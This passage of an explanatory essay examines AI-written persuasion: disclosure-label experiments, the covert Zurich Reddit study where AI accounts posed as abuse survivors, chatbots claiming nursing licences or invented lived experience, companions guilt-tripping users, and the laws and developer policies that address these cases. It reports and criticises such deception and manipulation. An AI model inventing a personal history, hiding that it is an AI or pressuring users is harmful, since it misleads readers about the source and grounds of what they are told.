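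Changing the instructions made more difference. When Diep repeated the neurosurgeon test with an added sentence instructing the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was roleplaying a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. The effect of the specific instruction varied across models, from a fall of 8 points to a rise of almost 90.

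### Whether knowing makes readers harder to persuade

A text might persuade readers just as well even if they all know an AI wrote it. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports an experiment by researchers at Stanford University and other institutions, who showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as drug imports and pay for college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI system had written the argument, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policies shifted by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no meaningful difference between the three groups.

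More than 90% of the participants who saw a label believed it. These included people who were falsely told that a human wrote the text, so they evidently could not tell from the text itself that an AI had written it.

The human label also partly tests whether claimed credentials persuade. Readers who were told that a human expert had written the argument found it no more persuasive than readers who were given no source. This is evidence against the view that identity is what persuades, but only for identities based on training, such as a policy expert's. None of the labels claimed authority from personal experience, as an abuse survivor does.

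Findings from conversations are less uniform. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues in which an LLM was about equally persuasive in dialogues whether people thought it was an AI or a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people were more open to persuasion when they thought their partner was an AI. An LLM wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some participants believed they were talking with another person.

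Participants who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their views more. Pilot studies suggested that they saw little point in arguing, because people considered AI harder to persuade and many thought it had no real opinion or only a fixed one. If the same holds for politics, labeling an AI's argument could make it more effective. But people may defend their political views more stubbornly than their exercise habits, whether they think they are talking with an AI or a person.

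An AI label might still weaken the authority of a role. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), groups of four or five people discussed AI in healthcare in a chatroom for ten minutes while a bot raised arguments that nobody had mentioned. The researchers counted how many different arguments each participant then expressed, which measures engagement rather than changes in opinion.

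In the second of their two experiments, with 2,611 people, labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference. Without the label, the bot's effect was 0.24 standard deviations larger when it was called "Alex (Moderator)" than when it was called "Alex". With the label, the gap was 0.08 and could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that a role has less influence once people know an AI fills it, because direct comparisons between labelled and unlabelled bots found no clear effect.

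Labels can also go unnoticed. In *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, Hedrih describes an experiment in which 774 German adults read a short nutrition text written by ChatGPT. About half of them were given a version with a note saying so, but 59% of this group later reported that the text had named no source. The note had no significant effect on how trustworthy or interesting people found the text.

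Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made their label much harder to miss by showing it on a card before the conversation and in a banner throughout, and 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. The chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies, moved opinions by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the label and 12.6 points without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from about −2 to +2.

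Nearly everyone in this experiment already knew they were talking with a chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. In the group without a label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their results don't show whether labels help in a social media feed, where readers may not know who or what wrote a post.

### Hiding a purpose and hiding the writer

A third group in the same experiment saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuading with facts, and the order to conceal its goal. The shift in opinion fell by about half, to 6.3 points. Participants in this group argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label.

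Tomaino's finding about arguing back fits this result. People argued less and changed their views more when they learned that their partner was an AI, but they argued more and changed their views less when they learned what the AI was instructed to do. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured arguing back only after measuring opinions, so they can't show that it caused the difference. Their notice also combined several facts, any one of which could have produced most of the effect.

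A vaguer warning may have no effect. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from an AI that favoured one side. Their views moved toward the AI's position, and telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. People who put an AI's suggestions into their own text may also be harder to protect than people who only read its arguments.

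In a preregistered field experiment, Kalla tested a hidden purpose over a much longer period, using a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used the persuasive chatbot for eight weeks, and another used an unmodified one. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

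| | Shift in attitudes | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation changed people's views more than ten times as much as eight weeks of quiet argument. Kalla concludes that survey experiments, which assign people to persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

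The chatbot hid its purpose, but its users knew it was a chatbot, so the small effect is weak evidence about covert agents that claim to be human. The effect also does not show that hiding a purpose makes persuasion weaker. The chatbot that hid its purpose could argue only when the subject came up, while the openly persuasive one discussed nothing else, so people may have seen far fewer arguments from the first.

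The experiments differ in what their participants knew:

| Setting | Did people know that an AI was writing? | Did they know that it wanted to change their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment on Reddit | No | They expected any reply to argue with them |
| Kalla, quiet persuasion | Yes | No |
| Kalla, open conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, no label | Almost all did | Partly, since a campaign for the policy had sent it |
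| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label and instructions | Yes | Yes, in detail |

The Reddit case is unusual because its users already expected disagreement, so they would have learned little from a notice that a commenter wanted to change their view. A notice that the commenter was an AI would have been new information, but the label experiments give little reason to think that it would have made the arguments much less convincing. The agents might still have earned fewer deltas if users had refused to read or reward comments from a bot on a forum that bans bots.

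### A labelled AI that still writes "as a nurse"

Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that disclosure rules are enough, and the experiments support that doubt, since a label alone rarely made a text less persuasive. The doubt also applies when operators follow the rules, because disclosing that an AI wrote a text doesn't limit what the AI may claim about itself.

Suppose a comment labeled "AI-generated" begins, "As a nurse, I can tell you that nobody on my ward walks out lightly." One reader may conclude that the nurse doesn't exist. Another may reasonably guess that a real nurse asked an AI to turn her notes into a comment, since people often use AI to improve their own writing. The label is accurate in both cases, so readers can't use it to tell whether the nurse is real.

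A model can disclose that it is an AI and still mislead the reader. Diep counted a response as disclosure if the model acknowledged being an AI, even when the same response continued to speak as a surgeon. The 66.6% disclosure rate Diep found with the instruction about the model's true nature may therefore include answers that mention both training data and years in the operating room. An operator could report a high disclosure rate for a model that still invents a past.

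None of the label experiments included a first-person claim of this kind, so they don't show how much it would persuade readers who know that an AI wrote it. Even readers who don't believe the nurse is real might remember what she said about the ward and come away with a false impression of why nurses strike. A label doesn't tell them that this detail was made up too.

Disclosure would still be useful for more than making readers harder to persuade. Moderators could remove AI comments from a forum that forbids them, and users could decide whether to tell a machine about their own lives. But both depend on the operator being honest, and an operator who sets up covert agents has already chosen to be dishonest. Legal duties to disclose have the same problem.

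Removing the invented nurse requires restricting the model's claim to be one. The comment could instead say "Nurses who have written about strikes describe them as a last resort" and link to what they wrote, which keeps the testimony and lets readers check it. One instruction nearly eliminated invented histories in Chen's test, so an honest operator may be able to prevent most of them with a sentence in the system prompt.

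## When a simulated identity wrongs the reader, and what the rules forbid

A model that writes "as a nurse" deceives readers who believe it, even if a label correctly tells them that an AI wrote the text. Whether it also manipulates them depends on what the claim leads them to do and on how one defines manipulation. Laws and company policies mostly address hidden AI authorship and false professional credentials. Few specifically cover an invented personal history, such as surviving abuse or caring for a parent.

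### What counts as deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A comment that nobody believes is therefore only an attempt to deceive. Deceiving someone doesn't require a false statement, and wearing a police uniform can be enough. An operator could deceive readers with accurate sentences about night shifts meant to make them think a nurse was writing.

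This definition is hard to apply to LLMs, because philosophers dispute whether they have beliefs or intentions. Sometimes the people using the model intend to deceive. The Zurich researchers knew that no abuse survivor had written the comments they approved, and their study depended on readers believing the accounts belonged to people. But a model can also invent a personal history that nobody requested or checked. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan hold that people can deceive unintentionally, while many others, including Thomas Carson, call the unintentional cases "misleading" and reserve "deceiving" for intentional ones.

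Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a definition of AI deception that doesn't require intent. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think about it. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well, because he wants conditions that researchers could roughly reproduce, so that regulators needn't decide for readers what it is rational to believe.

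A statement about a yes-or-no question is deceptive if it tends to leave the probability the reader gives to "yes" further from the one she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions than it was before she saw the statement.

Suppose a reader thinks it 40% likely that a strike ban would drive nurses out of their jobs, and would settle on 60% after studying the evidence. A comment that raises her estimate to 55% isn't deceptive on this question, but one that raises it to 90% is deceptive even if every sentence in it is true, because she ends up 30 points from her considered view instead of 20. If the first comment opened with a false "As a nurse", it could improve her estimate while deceiving her about its author.

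The definition has a gap when an operator hides the evidence. Tarsney counts information as available if humanity as a whole has access to it, for instance on the public internet. Until April 2025, the records showing that an AI had written the Reddit comments were private, so a reader who had studied everything public might still have believed the survivor was real. Taken literally, the definition might not count the comment as deceptive about its author.

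One of Tarsney's own proposals would help close this gap. He suggests requiring AI-generated content to identify the exact model and include the prompt and the full, unedited output. Few readers would have believed the survivor's story if it had come with a prompt that allowed the model to make up a persona.

*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, also defines deception without considering intention. The definition covers material misrepresentation in a conversation, including claims about identity or status that go beyond the auditor's chosen reference facts and documents. An auditor who knows the writer is a model can therefore classify "I am a survivor" as deceptive, but an ordinary reader lacks the facts to do so.

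### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but they haven't agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, some as trickery, and some as pressure that falls short of coercion.

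A false identity usually misleads readers by giving them a false premise to reason from, rather than by bypassing their reasoning. Someone who believes a commenter is a nurse, for example, may sensibly trust what the commenter says about hospitals. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits the covert comments well, because their readers knew that the writer wanted to change their view but not that the experience behind the argument was invented. The main objection to the definition is that nagging and guilt trips also seem manipulative, even though they are usually obvious to the target.

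The account of manipulation as trickery fits a false identity most closely. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Ten years of work on a ward would be a good reason to trust someone about nurses, but not if those years were invented. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that the trickery account works for people who use AI as a tool to manipulate others, but less well when the system itself produces manipulative text without anyone intending it.

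Two other accounts are easier to apply to such cases. Michael Klenk calls influence manipulative if the influencer disregards whether the method reveals good reasons to the target, which would cover an operator who keeps whatever wording gets results. Tarsney looks instead at the outcome, and calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move the reader toward a choice that she would regard as worse under semi-ideal conditions.

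### Four cases

| Case | Deceptive? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|
| Covert agent posing as an abuse survivor | Yes | Yes, on the trickery and hidden-influence accounts |
| Labelled chatbot claiming a nursing licence | Yes, if the user believes that a licensed nurse is responsible for the advice | Yes, if the claim is why the user follows the advice |
| Companion playing a character at the user's request | No, as long as the user knows it is a game | Not by playing the character, though it could still pressure the user |
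| Support bot that writes "I have been in similar situations" | Yes, if deception doesn't require intention | Yes, if the operator doesn't care whether the claim is true |

The covert survivor is the clearest case, because people posted a history they knew was false where readers would take it as true. The comment could deceive everyone who read the thread, not only the person it answered. It is harder to say whether the comment was manipulative under Tarsney's definition. A user who awards a delta loses little, but someone who confides their own experience of abuse to a supposed fellow survivor may well regret it on learning the truth.

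A user can learn from the chatbot's label that software wrote the text, but not whether a nurse supervises or checks it. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Judith Simon distinguishes false content, such as invented references, from the mistaken belief that a system is a friend or therapist. The claim to hold a nursing licence can similarly mislead a user into believing that the advice comes with a nurse's training and accountability. A user who finds the claim absurd isn't deceived, but one who stops taking a medicine because "a nurse" advised it has acted on a false reason.

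The companion is different because its user agreed to the fiction. Carson holds that a false statement is a lie only in a context where the speaker guarantees its truth, and a game of make-believe isn't one. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius similarly argued that someone who has expressly agreed to hear untruths has given up the right to object to them. On either view, a companion that says "My shift on the ward was awful" is speaking a line of dialogue, not lying.

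That consent has limits. *REALITYTEST* describes companionship and role-play as settings in which people start out knowing that they are talking to an AI but may lose track of this over time. A user who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person is no longer role-playing, and an in-character "yes" would deceive them. Asking for a character also doesn't mean consenting to everything the character does. A companion that makes its user feel guilty for logging off is pressuring them, even if they have no false beliefs.

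*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) discusses how users contribute to their own deception by chatbots. It suggests adding friction to conversations with them, for instance by raising awareness or giving users tools to intervene. A companion app could step out of character at intervals. This would suit people who enjoy the fiction but sometimes forget that it is fiction, though it might annoy those who never forget.

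The support bot is the hardest case, because its developers may have asked only for a warm reply. If so, the bot misleads the caregiver but does not deceive them on the traditional definition. Chisholm and Feehan also count it as deception to intentionally let someone acquire or keep a false belief. By their account, developers who find such claims in the logs and let the bot keep making them because users like them would be deceiving those users by omission.

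Grotius offers a possible defence of the support bot. He held that comforting a sick friend with a falsehood does no wrong if one can reasonably presume the friend's consent. But it is hard to presume consent from caregivers who turned to peers to hear from someone who has been through the same thing. The false claim may also lead them to disclose more about themselves. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single self-disclosure by a chatbot had this effect.

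### The Zurich researchers' defence

The Zurich researchers defended their experiment as low-risk, pointed out that a person had reviewed every comment, and argued that the benefits to the public outweighed the risks.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the claim that the study was low-risk. In a post quoted by Retraction Watch, she called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen and said the forum's reaction showed it had caused harm.

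By the researchers' figures, the accounts wrote only about 0.2% of the forum's comments. But the harm from false testimony depends on its share of the personal stories on the same subject. Suppose 20 commenters describe being abused in a given month, and one of them is an AI. Then 5% of those stories are false, and a reader who can't tell which one is false has some reason to doubt all 20, including the 19 from real survivors.

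The invented accounts may also misinform readers about the group. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article asked whether an AI's "single Black parent" reflects actual single Black parents or a remix of stereotypes. The worry is reasonable, since models often describe groups as outsiders imagine them. A reader who learns about abuse from an invented survivor may form a false picture of it, even if the comment doesn't change their view on the question being debated.

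The human review did little to prevent this kind of harm. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes it as a check for "harmful or unethical content", which can catch insults or dangerous advice. An invented survivor's story contains neither. It is wrong because it is false, and the reviewer already knew that, so the review makes the deception look more deliberate.

Even a study that harmed nobody could have wronged its readers. Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target, because people also object to being manipulated for their own good. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes between harm from the outcome of persuasion and harm from the process. It counts deception as a serious process harm because it "always" circumvents a person's rational decision-making. "Always" is too strong, since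 a deceived reader may reason well from what she has been told, but she can't weigh an argument properly if she is wrong about its source.

The appeal to public benefit is the strongest part of the defence. Most philosophers accept that manipulation can sometimes be justified, for example to make a captured terrorist reveal where a bomb is hidden. A common view is that manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it, as when manipulation is the least wrongful way to prevent a great harm.

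The researchers had some grounds for this claim, because people who know they are in a study may not react as they would to a malicious operator on a real forum. That was a reason to hide that an AI was writing, but it didn't justify inventing a survivor. The researchers could have told the models not to claim any personal history and still measured how persuasive undisclosed AI was. This would also have largely answered Willison's objection that the models could make things up.

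The researchers also had ways to obtain some form of consent. Hackenburg and colleagues later recruited volunteers for their comparison of AI with expert persuaders and didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. This isn't a perfect substitute, because volunteers know they are in a study. Another commenter on Retraction Watch's article adapted an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, who suggests that when details must stay secret, one can still ask people to approve the general type of secret. The researchers could have asked the forum whether it would accept some deceptive posts for research, without saying when they would appear or who would write them.

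The forum would probably have refused, but the commenter argued that expecting a refusal never justifies not asking. A third commenter thought that consent might be unnecessary if the benefit to society were large enough. Permission from the moderators would have resolved the complaint about the community's rules, but it wouldn't have counted as consent from each person who replied to an invented survivor.

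### Warmth without a false past

The purpose of peer-like AI support is easier to defend, since it is meant to help the person reading the reply. But the benefits of a quick, private and warm reply don't depend on a false past. Goel and colleagues propose keeping the warmth and dropping the invented experience, which seems feasible because GPT-4o-mini's replies in their study mostly did both.

A bot's false past might still comfort a caregiver more than a reply without one, and Goel and colleagues haven't compared how caregivers feel after each. But they cite research in which people found artificial expressions of empathy convincing only until they learned their source. Comfort that depends on a false belief may be lost in the same way, and a caregiver who discovers the truth could also distrust the bot's practical advice.

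Goel and colleagues also suggest passing on real caregivers' stories with a clear source, but a support system that names its sources would make those caregivers easier to trace. In their own paper, they paraphrased caregivers' posts to reduce that risk. People who describe a parent's decline on a forum have shared it with other caregivers, and may not want a company's chatbot to repeat it. The designers would need stories that people have contributed for this purpose, perhaps labelled "from a daughter who cared for her father" instead of with a name.

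Goel and colleagues also recommend referring caregivers to human peers, but caregivers may then have to wait for an answer. A system could offer validation and practical information immediately and suggest a forum or support group for later, without pretending to be a peer.

### European law

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to all AI systems within its scope, whatever their risk category, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. It requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

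The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Houthoff's *AI Act* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that the regulation delayed other parts of the Act but left most of Article 50 unchanged. The main exception is for generative systems already on the market before 2 August, whose providers have until 2 December 2026 to meet the requirements for AI-generated content, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

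On 20 July, the European Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50. They aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* warns that an exclusion that seems to apply under the Act's text may be narrower under the guidelines.

A company that ran covert agents like those on Reddit would now probably violate Article 50. A university might not, because the Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 50 separately requires labels on AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Zurich researchers reviewed their comments but posted them from anonymous accounts, which hardly counts as taking editorial responsibility.

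Article 50 doesn't limit what a labelled AI may claim about itself. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, with a similar condition. An AI posing as a nurse might meet this standard if it talked someone out of necessary treatment, but it would not if it only changed someone's mind in a debate about strikes.

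Neither article generally prevents a model from inferring a reader's politics or ethnicity from their comments. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, is more relevant because it restricts processing personal data that reveals political opinions or ethnic origin.

### American law

California's bot-disclosure law, as enacted in 2018, applies only when someone uses a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It would not cover a covert agent that argues about teachers' pay outside an election campaign. *REALITYTEST* describes the law more broadly, as requiring AI systems to disclose that they are artificial, and Tarsney describes it as requiring labels on AI-generated content.

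Another California law, in force since January 2026, covers the chatbot that claims a nursing licence. It forbids AI systems to use terms, in their advertising or output, implying that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. Labelling the chatbot as AI is therefore no defence. But the law concerns licences, so a chatbot that claims to have cared for its own mother doesn't violate it.

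In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, two services where users can create and talk to AI characters. He alleged that AI chatbots had impersonated licensed mental health professionals and invented qualifications.

Since October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has banned reviews and testimonials, including AI-written ones, by people who don't exist or who never used the product. The rule applies to businesses and what they sell, so it doesn't cover arguments on a debate forum.

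### Platform and developer rules

Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation is hard to apply to invented people. Impersonation usually means posing as a particular person or organization, and the covert accounts didn't copy any real survivor. One of r/ChangeMyView's moderators claimed that the accounts broke the rule, but that is debatable. The forum's own ban on bots and undisclosed AI comments is clearer, but it applies only there.

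The Zurich researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At the time, OpenAI's usage policies required chatbots to disclose that they were AI unless this was obvious, and prohibited false online engagement such as fake comments. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 prohibited presenting the model's output as human-written and inferring sensitive information about people without the legal right to do so. The second rule is relevant to the profiles of the forum's users.

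Those policies apply to customers, but Anthropic also instructs the model itself through the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Operators may give Claude a different name and personality, but if someone sincerely asks, Claude should never deny being an AI. The constitution's honesty standards cover sincere statements but not role-play that a user has set up, much as Carson separates guaranteed statements from make-believe. By that standard, Claude could play a nurse for a user who wants a story, but shouldn't tell a caregiver that it has looked after its own mother.

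The table shows what each rule specifically covers.

| Rule | Hidden AI authorship | False credentials | False lived experience | Targeting by inferred traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Only if it exploits certain vulnerabilities, with significant harm |
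| California bot law (2018) | Only for sales and votes | No | No | No |
| California health-licence law | No | Health professions only | No | No |
| US rule on fake reviews | No | No | Only in reviews and testimonials | No |
| Reddit's impersonation rule | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| r/ChangeMyView's AI rules | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 policy | Yes | Bans unlicensed professional practice | No specific rule | Yes, without a legal right |
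| Claude's constitution | Yes, if the user sincerely asks | Yes, if sincerely claimed | Yes, if sincerely claimed | No specific rule |

The largest gap in the law is false claims of lived experience. Article 5 applies only to cases of significant harm, and the American rule covers only what businesses sell. But the American rule shows that regulators can define an invented experience without banning fiction or role-play. A similar rule for support services could forbid an AI from presenting a personal history as real. It would cover "I have been in similar situations" even when the user knows that software wrote it.
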